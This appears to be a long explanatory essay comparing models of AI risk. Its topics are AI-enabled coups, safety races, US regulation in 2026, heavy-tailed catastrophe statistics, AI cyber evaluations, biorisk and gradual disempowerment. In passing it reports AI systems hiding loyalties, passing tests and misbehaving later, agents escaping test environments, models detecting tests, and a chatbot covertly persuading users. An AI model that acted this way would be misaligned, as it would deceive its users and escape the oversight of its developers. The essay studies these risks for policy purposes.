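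| How does it lead to power? | The system gathers money, computers and access | The leader puts obedient AI into the army and civil service, or keeps the best systems for a small circle |
| Why does oversight fail? | The system passes its tests and misbehaves later | The overseers answer to the leader, accept a legal excuse or have weaker AI |
| Why can't people reverse it? | They can no longer correct the system or shut it down | The ruler no longer needs anyone who might refuse |

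The coup argument starts from the fact that many people have sought power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The argument therefore doesn't need to show that an unintended goal would lead a machine to seek power, which is the step Thorstad attacks in the case for AI takeover. But it does depend on institutions handing over weapons and offices to AI, whereas a misaligned system might not need their consent.

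Solving alignment would not prevent a coup. A coup might also succeed if alignment is unsolved, because a leader who wrongly believes that his robots are loyal could use them to seize power and later lose it to them. The coup would then be an early stage of an AI takeover.

On AXRP, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance, behind AI takeover. He would still put extra effort into coups first, because fewer people work on them. He placed coups above terrorist attacks with AI-designed pathogens because many people want power and could keep it for a very long time, while few want to kill everyone. He said he had not examined this comparison in depth.

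### Would such a coup fail anyway?

One reason for doubt is that people can make a country ungovernable. Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society would no longer cooperate. He replies that sufficiently powerful AI could do the work of the people who withdraw. This is true only if AI can run most of an economy as well as an army. A leader who seized power before then, with loyal robots but still dependent on human power engineers and lorry drivers, would face much the same trouble as the officers in Ghana.

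Podcast host Daniel Filan asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop the plot. One of Davidson's answers is exclusive access, but this looks weaker when several leading companies have similarly capable AI, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did in 2026. His stronger answer is that the government owns the army's machines and decides what software they run, so an opponent's AI can give excellent advice but has no authority to command drones.

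Filan also argued that plotters should fear their own AI systems. A company head who has seen a system hide its loyalty to him from others has reason to wonder whether it is also hiding something from him. Even a 5 per cent chance of that might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company that considers a system safe enough to sell would probably consider it safe enough for a plot. He conceded that plotters would have to spread the system faster, so fear of misalignment could hold some of them back. If so, a widely trusted solution to alignment would remove one deterrent.

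The remedies in Forethought's report are meant to restore other people's ability to block a seizure of power. Developers would train systems to obey the law and let outside auditors check for hidden loyalties. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough machines to take over. Developers would also share powerful systems with auditors, legislators from all major parties and other trusted groups. Wider sharing can also help terrorists and hostile states, so it is in tension with nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but expects contracts and disclosure rules to be harder to remove once other powerful people rely on them.

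### Can chatbots talk a country round?

A leader who wants to dismantle checks on their power through elections needs public support. Davidson cited early studies of AI persuasion as a sign that AI might supply it. Researchers published much better evidence in 2026.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The conversations in the first study lasted about 14 minutes, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

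| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false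 claims.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who chatted about another subject, those who spoke to canvassers gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who spoke to AI gave about 21 pence more. However, among people the researchers reached again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

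In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study and went through the material it gave them. Everyday users choose their own subjects, so a company that wanted to influence them secretly would have to wait for a relevant conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this by building a working chatbot and recruiting 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly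 argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by about 21.

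Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had picked one that comes up easily and later added prompts about the economy. Those who did changed their views only a little. The relevant sentences totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group, which fits Hackenburg's finding about volume. Users also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

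A company that secretly changed its chatbot's instructions would therefore probably gain little influence over an election and would risk losing customers. This estimate of influence may be too high because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, or too low because they kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. The risk of losing customers would disappear in a country where the state allowed only one chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence more openly by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

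In Singh's account, a military coup depends on soldiers believing that everyone else has given in, and none of these experiments measured that kind of belief. The soldiers don't have to like the new regime, so a false announcement at the right moment might be enough to create that belief without changing their politics.

### Why rivals cut safety

A race can lead to disaster even if everyone in it is sensible. For example, two companies might each have a new model and a choice between testing it for six months and releasing it immediately. The first to release wins a market worth 100, and they split it if they release together. Each untested release has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out both companies' gains.

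If both companies test, each gets 50. If only one skips the tests, it can expect 90 and its rival gets nothing. If both skip them, the chance of avoiding disaster is 81 per cent and each can expect 40.5. Skipping is better for each company whatever the other does, although both would do better if both tested than if both skipped. If both skip, everyone else faces a 19 per cent chance of disaster.

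Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a fuller model of such a race in 2013. They found that more teams and greater hostility between them can raise the danger, and that it also rises when teams know more about one another's progress. This complicates the case for the transparency that coup researchers recommend, because a company that learns it is slightly behind has a stronger reason to cut corners.

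The objection that companies would not gamble with their own survival is partly right. In the example, a company that trusted its rival to test would also test if it thought that releasing without tests would more likely than not cause disaster. But few developers think a single release is nearly that dangerous, and a company that expects its rival to skip the tests gains nothing by waiting.

States face similar pressure. Forethought expects AI to speed up weapons research so much that armies, afraid of falling behind, will deploy autonomous systems before anyone has settled whom those systems should obey. So a race can make a coup easier even though none of the competing states wants one.

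A fine of 41 for each untested release would make testing pay better whatever the rival did. But the regulator would have to know which releases were untested and be able to fine both companies. A rival in another country might ignore the fine.

### Regulation without a law: the United States in 2026

The American government tightened its control over AI in 2026 without a new law from Congress. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework covering the most capable models.

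Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes how the order works. The National Security Agency assesses a model's hacking abilities through a classified procedure and decides whether the framework covers it. The developer then gives the government access up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which the public must get the model. It does state that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

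Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such controls normally restrict who abroad can receive a technology, and the Brennan Center (2026) called these a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. But the American public lost access too. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch.

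Adam Conner makes the fullest case that this is a licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He argues that the steps together created a licence, though no single one did, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic and would treat the next request as a threat. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached the same conclusion in June. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves private releases. Two people familiar with the matter said in the same story that officials were deciding which companies could use new models.

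The critics have the better argument about the order's effect. If a company is afraid to sell its product until officials agree, it is under a licensing system, however the order is worded. But an ordinary licence comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The government finished its framework in early August without publishing it, and was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

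### Weak rules or arbitrary power?

People who want stricter regulation and people who fear an overbearing government can both point to these events.

| What happened | Why it suggests weak rules | Why it suggests arbitrary power |
|---|---|---|
| The framework is voluntary and has no statute behind it | A careless developer could stay out | Officials can apply pressure by other means, with no specific law to limit them |
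| The tests are secret | Outsiders can't judge whether they would catch a dangerous model | Officials could treat two similar models differently |
| Nobody has defined "trusted partners" | A partner with poor security could get early access | Allies could get access while opponents wait |
| Export controls removed models already on the market | The government acted only after release | One department could withdraw a product with little public explanation |

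In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) takes the first view, that the order outlines a workable system but the president failed to make it mandatory. After AI agents escaped their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likewise called voluntary company reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reports and powers to investigate.

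As an example of the second worry, Conner says officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including over what its models may output. Both sources warn of possible abuse rather than report actual cases.

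The two complaints are compatible, because a government can lack the experts to test a model properly and still have the power to ruin the company that made it. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, making both points. He said there had been no preparatory work or hiring of experts, and that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

The coup argument makes the question of who gets access more important. Forethought recommends government oversight of leading developers as one remedy, but with access spread across both branches of government, the main parties and independent auditors. An access list drawn up in private by the executive and the companies is closer to the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

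Regulation can also do harm by slowing the wrong companies. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, warns that the restrictions could hold back American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their models. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The delays so far were short, at 19 days for Anthropic's models and less than two weeks between OpenAI's limited release and the reported approval, so the companies probably didn't lose much ground. Uncertainty about the next decision may do more harm, because companies can't plan for rules they haven't seen.

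### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would do the least to strengthen weak rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, turning the informal licence into a legal one. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and let the government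 limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a long delay in a year when new models appeared every few months.

Like the fine in the race example, the liability rule makes carelessness expensive without requiring officials to foresee every danger. The power to block models addresses the problem of weak rules but could worsen the problem of arbitrary power. Conner wants any such power to be temporary and to come with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and a way for Congress to overturn the decision. Those conditions matter at least as much as the choice between the bills, because a future president would inherit the same power.

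### The Paris Call

No American law can bind a Chinese developer, so regulating the race also requires agreement between countries. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, shows how much they had agreed on by then. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

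In the two-company example, a promise to test helps only if both companies make it and each can see whether the other keeps it. The Call fails the first condition because the two leading states, the United States and China, and the leading companies Google and Meta did not sign it. It hardly addresses the second, since a company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate.

The promise of alerts is more useful, because a warning about a new kind of accident can help a developer even if its competitors keep racing. It is also easier to check, because after the next serious incident at a signatory, outsiders can ask how soon the others heard about it.

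### Why this model treats unchecked control as binding

Supporters of this model think the most important risk is that people will lose the means to check whoever directs powerful AI. As long as courts, legislatures, competitors and ordinary officials can still refuse to go along, a country can correct a reckless company or repeal a bad law. Once they can't, better alignment only gives the people in charge a more reliable tool. Institutions also affect how much alignment work developers do, as the fine in the race example shows.

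People who see alignment as the binding constraint disagree with this model partly over what will happen first. Human leaders will have the first opportunity to seize power if armies and civil services are automated before AI systems can evade all control. If AI systems can evade all control before then, good rules for who commands them may not help.

Worry about coups should ease if armed forces keep people in posts where they could stop an operation by refusing to take part, or if no leading developer gets more than a few months ahead of the others. It should grow if one office gains sole command of autonomous weapons. If a large company repeatedly held back a finished model while its rivals sold theirs, that would be evidence against the race argument. The worry about regulation would seem less justified if Congress passed clear rules, a court struck down an improper restriction and the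 administration complied.

The whole model would be hardest to defend if a misaligned system caused a catastrophe even though its developer faced no serious competition, had given competent regulators full access and was under no pressure from a leader seeking power, because sound politics would not have been enough to prevent it.

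## The long-tail model: rare events with extreme losses

Supporters of the long-tail model argue that most of the expected harm from AI may come from events too rare to appear in ordinary records, such as an engineered pandemic or the collapse of a national power grid. A terrorist, a misaligned system or a careless engineer could each cause such an event, so a person can accept the model without deciding which of them is the most dangerous.

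Most accidents stay small because the damage stops near where it started. In an extreme event, something triggers the harm, nobody contains it, and it spreads until emergency services cannot cope. A pathogen spreads by copying itself in each person it infects, while infrastructure failures spread because services depend on one another. When the electricity fails, so do water pumps, card payments and mobile networks, all of which repair crews need. Chin draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex and tightly linked systems, small failures can combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw. In 2017, Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, but it spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage.

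### How much of the loss lies in the worst 1 per cent

The heaviest 1 per cent of adults account for only around 2 per cent of all adults' weight, because nobody weighs 100 times as much as anyone else. Losses from disasters can differ by factors of thousands or millions. A common way to describe such losses is the Pareto distribution:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a, for any x above m

Here m is the smallest loss that counts as an event, and the exponent a sets how quickly larger events become rarer. Events ten times as large are 1,000 times as rare when a = 3, but only about 16 times as rare when a = 1.2, so in the second case large events still account for much of the total loss.

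When a is above 1, the average loss is m × a / (a − 1). The worst fraction p of events begins at a loss of m × p^(−1/a). Adding up the expected loss beyond that point and dividing by the average gives a short formula:

share of expected loss from the worst fraction p = p^((a − 1) / a)

For the worst 1 per cent at a = 1.2, this is 0.01^(0.2/1.2), or about 46 per cent.

| Exponent a | Events more than 100 times the minimum | Share of loss from the worst 1% | Share of loss from the worst 0.1% |
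|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 158 | 66% | 53% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 251 | 46% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 1% |

The exponent matters a great deal for policy. Suppose a safety programme halves the damage from 99 per cent of events but does nothing about the worst 1 per cent. The programme removes nearly half of the expected loss if a = 3, but only about 27 per cent if a = 1.2. Its yearly figures would look equally good in both cases until one of the worst events happened.

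### When the average stops being a guide

When a = 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. Losses between $1 million and $10 million add as much to the average as losses between $10 million and $100 million, and each later tenfold band adds the same amount. Because the number of bands is unlimited, the average has no upper limit. When a is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

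Any real list of past losses still has an average, but that average tends to rise as the list gets longer, jumping with each new record. An insurer that set its premiums from the last ten years' average would sooner or later face a claim it could not pay. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found this pattern in a 2020 study of 72 major epidemics from the past 2,500 years. The tail was so heavy that, taken at face value, the distribution had no finite average.

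AI has no comparable record. Suppose an analyst estimates from 20 serious incidents that a is 1.5. The standard error is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of events, or 0.34, so the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.8 to 2.2. If a is 0.8, losses have no finite average. If it is 2.2, the worst 1 per cent of events account for about 8 per cent of total losses. Narrowing the range to plus or minus 0.1 would take around 860 incidents, and the estimate would still depend on the assumptions that losses follow a Pareto distribution and that AI does not change much from year to year.

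A short record also tends to make the average loss seem too low. There is an 82 per cent chance that 20 events include none of the worst 1 per cent. If the true value of a is 1.2, the average loss is six times the minimum, but the average for events outside the worst 1 per cent is only about 3.2 times the minimum. An analyst relying on such a record would probably underestimate the average loss by almost half.

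### Weitzman's argument about catastrophic losses

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman examined how this kind of ignorance affects cost-benefit analysis of climate change. Scientists had limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they could not rule out an extreme response. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about a model's parameters can give its forecasts a heavy tail even if the underlying process has a thin one.

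Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and that its value grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The result depends on whether the probability of worse outcomes falls faster than the value of protection rises. If each tenfold drop in consumption is 32 times less likely than the last but makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable, each drop adds about three times as much to the expected value of protection as the one before. The total is then infinite, which he called the "dismal theorem".

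Weitzman thought an analyst had to cap the value of avoiding ruin, and he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. He showed that the result of the analysis would depend heavily on the cap and on the assumed tail, and much less on the most likely outcomes. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result holds only under quite special assumptions and would justify unlimited spending against any tiny chance of total ruin, including an asteroid strike.

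The point about ignorance applies even more strongly to AI than to climate change. Climate researchers can draw on physics and on ice cores that go back hundreds of thousands of years, while people who study AI accidents have a few years of incidents, involving models that developers replace every few months.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Weitzman's argument concerns outcomes that people cannot rule out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect the tail to get heavier over time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

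Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because building them takes scarce materials and a large industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built them from ordinary household supplies. He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

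The danger in his example comes from the number of people who could act. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon in any given year. If 100 people can make it, the yearly chance that somebody uses it is about 1 in 10,000. If a million people can, the chance is 63 per cent. The share of people willing to use the weapon is the same in both cases, but a century of safety when only 100 people could make it would be almost no evidence of safety once a million can. AI could cause this increase by giving ordinary people abilities that only trained specialists had before.

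Bostrom's main remedies are much closer surveillance of individuals and stronger global government. Both would also help a leader planning an AI-enabled coup, and Bostrom discusses the danger of tyranny. Another possibility is to make society more resilient by strengthening its defences, whoever has the AI. Better vaccines or faster software repairs could reduce a potential catastrophe to a manageable loss. The hypothesis is most convincing for technologies that make attack much easier than defence, and nobody has shown that AI will always be one of them.

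### How much should a tiny probability count?

Critics of tail arguments point out that real losses are bounded. No pandemic can kill more than about 8 billion people, so the average is always finite. This solves the mathematical puzzle, but most of the practical problem remains. For epidemics that kill at least 1,000 people, with a = 0.8, the average death toll is about 44,000 if the worst possible event kills 80 million, and about 116,000 if it kills 8 billion. The median is about 2,400 in both cases, so a planner who studied typical epidemics would learn little about the average.

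A stronger objection is that expected loss gives too much influence to whoever imagines the biggest disaster. Someone might propose a one-in-a-trillion danger to 10,000 trillion future lives, which has an expected loss of 10,000 lives, more than that of many hazards that kill people every year. A rival could then invent an equally unlikely disaster that precautions against the first would cause. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and some would ignore any probability below a cut-off. But a cut-off is arbitrary, because anyone can split one risk into smaller ones that each fall below it.

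This objection is much stronger against speculative extinction scenarios than against pandemics. COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza each killed millions of people, so the case for worrying about pandemics doesn't depend on an invented mechanism or a minuscule probability. A sensible rule is to ask for evidence that each step in a chain of events is possible before multiplying the chain's probability by the size of the loss.

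The hardest problem for the long-tail model is that forecasters may be unable to tell a yearly chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, although the expected losses differ by a factor of 100. They can learn the difference from experience only very slowly. Fifty years without the event have a probability of 61 per cent if the yearly chance is 1 in 100 and 99.5 per cent if it is 1 in 10,000. It would take about 300 such years to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and the technology would change in that time.

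Some decisions don't depend on resolving this uncertainty. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and a $50 million yearly programme would cut its probability by a tenth. The programme pays for itself if the yearly chance of a pandemic is above 1 in 20,000, so both forecasters should support it. If the programme costs $500 million, the break-even chance is 1 in 2,000 and their disagreement affects the decision. Tail arguments therefore support cheap precautions more strongly than expensive ones, at least until someone can narrow the estimates.

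### Cyberattacks: the tests and the attacks of late 2026

The best recent evidence on whether AI makes extreme events easier to trigger comes from computer security. In April 2026, the model Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

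By December, two newer OpenAI models had passed a much harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had spent five months building it with a security firm, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, its immediate predecessor.

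The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A break-in at one company is also much less serious than a national emergency. Even so, the institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

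For the long-tail model, the cost of a break-in may matter more than the skill involved. Governments have long been able to break into well-defended networks, but only with expert teams. If a comparable attempt costs a few hundred dollars, more people can make one, as in Bostrom's example. Safeguards on commercial models slow this down, but only until models that anyone can download have a similar ability.

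Outside the laboratory, attackers have so far used AI mainly for ordinary attacks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy and easy to detect, though future tools might not be.

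This finding is only partly reassuring. If the number of attacks rises tenfold and the distribution of their sizes stays the same, extreme attacks also become ten times as frequent, even without new techniques. NotPetya did much of its damage through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. But if ordinary precautions stop most attacks before they spread, they could thin the tail even as attempts increase.

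Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI can find old weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Martin also reports that the team behind Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Attackers can no longer use a repaired flaw on an updated machine, so these repairs show that defenders benefit from AI too.

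### The PHP flaws of October 2026

One episode that autumn came much closer to being a rare event with extreme losses. PHP is a programming language that powers about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in (The PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026).

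*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers left them alone. In 2026, another team used AI to help develop working attacks. The team told the PHP Foundation privately, and over several months the foundation got fixes to the largest hosting companies before publishing them.

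The plan largely worked, but only narrowly. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) found that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the public fix, and that "mass activity" followed soon after the fix. Many attempts do not necessarily mean many successful break-ins, a distinction reflected in SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of mass hacks, concluded, "We got lucky", partly because the flaws were hard to exploit.

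By December some people wondered whether they had panicked over nothing, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The absence of a disaster can't settle this, because it is consistent with both a successful repair and a false alarm. It would help to know how many large hosts were still exposed on 17 October and what the early attackers could have reached.

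Near misses like this are useful because they are more common than catastrophes, so an analyst can collect 50 of them and learn which barriers failed and how often only the last one held. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also judged that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic AI risks remain "insufficiently understood".

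### What official reports show about biological risk

A pandemic is the standard example of a tail event, but the evidence that AI makes one more likely is less direct than the cyber evidence. Researchers can test whether AI supplies knowledge and, in harmless experiments, whether it improves practical skill, but they can't ethically test whether someone would then cause an epidemic.

The results on knowledge are worrying. In a 2025 test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists. AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems in areas including chemistry and biology. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people without expertise were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for one difficult virology task with AI as with the internet alone.

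Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. In a mid-2025 trial, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks. About 5 per cent of those who could use AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. The models tested are also more than a year old, and later ones may be more helpful.

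Chin noted in 2025 that there were no credible claims that AI models had suggested new routes to biological weapons. But a novice who can follow a known route is already dangerous, and the number of people able to do so could grow without any scientific discovery.

The developers that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out helping novices were responding to the limits of their tests, not to an estimate of how likely an attack was. Tests can also miss a dangerous ability if the model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma", because governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. For a pandemic, conclusive evidence might come only from the event itself, so the case for modest precautions is fairly strong even though the probability is very uncertain.

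### How the law defines a catastrophe

Lawmakers have to say which risks a company must manage, so they have to decide where the tail begins. California did this with numbers. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

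- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks instead: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets no casualty figure for them. According to Chin, the characteristics the code uses to select risks include whether the harm moves fast, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to do disproportionate damage. Unlike California's numbers, which measure how large an event is, most of these characteristics describe how an event becomes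 extreme.

| Definition | Where the tail begins | Must it be one incident? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, with no number | No |
| Chin | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | No |
| Bostrom | 15% of the world's population killed, or global output more than halved for over a decade | No |

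California's threshold for catastrophe is low compared with others in this debate. A factory explosion that injures 51 people and a pandemic that kills 50 million both count as catastrophic if AI plays the required part. The threshold is reasonable for deciding which companies need a safety plan, but it gives those companies no reason to put more effort into preventing the pandemic.

A court can apply a numerical limit, and a developer can't escape it by arguing over whether a harm was "systemic". But the limit leaves out smaller incidents, which can add up to more than the large ones. Suppose the limit is $1 billion of damage, and losses from AI incidents follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and a = 1.2. Only about one incident in 4,000 exceeds the limit, and those few account for 25 per cent of the expected loss. If a is 1.05, incidents above the limit account for 71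 per cent. A single-incident rule therefore captures most of the harm only if the tail is very heavy, and nobody can yet measure how heavy it is.

The law also doesn't cover most near misses. SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but most of its categories apply only after someone has been hurt. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Developers would not have to report a flaw like the one in PHP, which was repaired just in time, although regulators could learn the most about the tail from such cases.

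The California definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a president who used AI to remove checks on his power by legal means. Finally, some harms never produce an incident. If AI gradually took over the work of a million people, some of them could lose their homes and most of their influence over employers and politicians, even though no single day's damage would come near $1 billion.

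## The economic-systemic model: people losing income and influence

The economic-systemic model covers harm that builds up over years without any single incident. People often conflate two claims about this harm. The first is that some workers are already losing jobs or wages to AI, which economists can measure. The second is that people in general could lose so much influence over the economy, culture and the state that they could never regain it, which is the extreme form of gradual disempowerment. Either claim could be true without the other, and the job statistics of 2026 are mostly relevant to the first.

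### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the long-run claim. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but mostly because these systems can't run without people. A café chain sells coffee that people like because its customers have wages to spend, and it offers its baristas bearable conditions because it can't open without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP and pay for work about 60 per cent, and labour's share has stayed stable for over a century.

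AI could remove the need for human labor. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, but AI may be able to do that part too. Employers would have strong reasons to switch, because they can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a person takes years to train and comes with payroll taxes and safety rules. A firm that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to firms that switched. Expecting AI to replace workers can also speed up the switch. If students stop training as translators because they expect AI to take the work, companies will soon find few translators to hire and will turn to AI.

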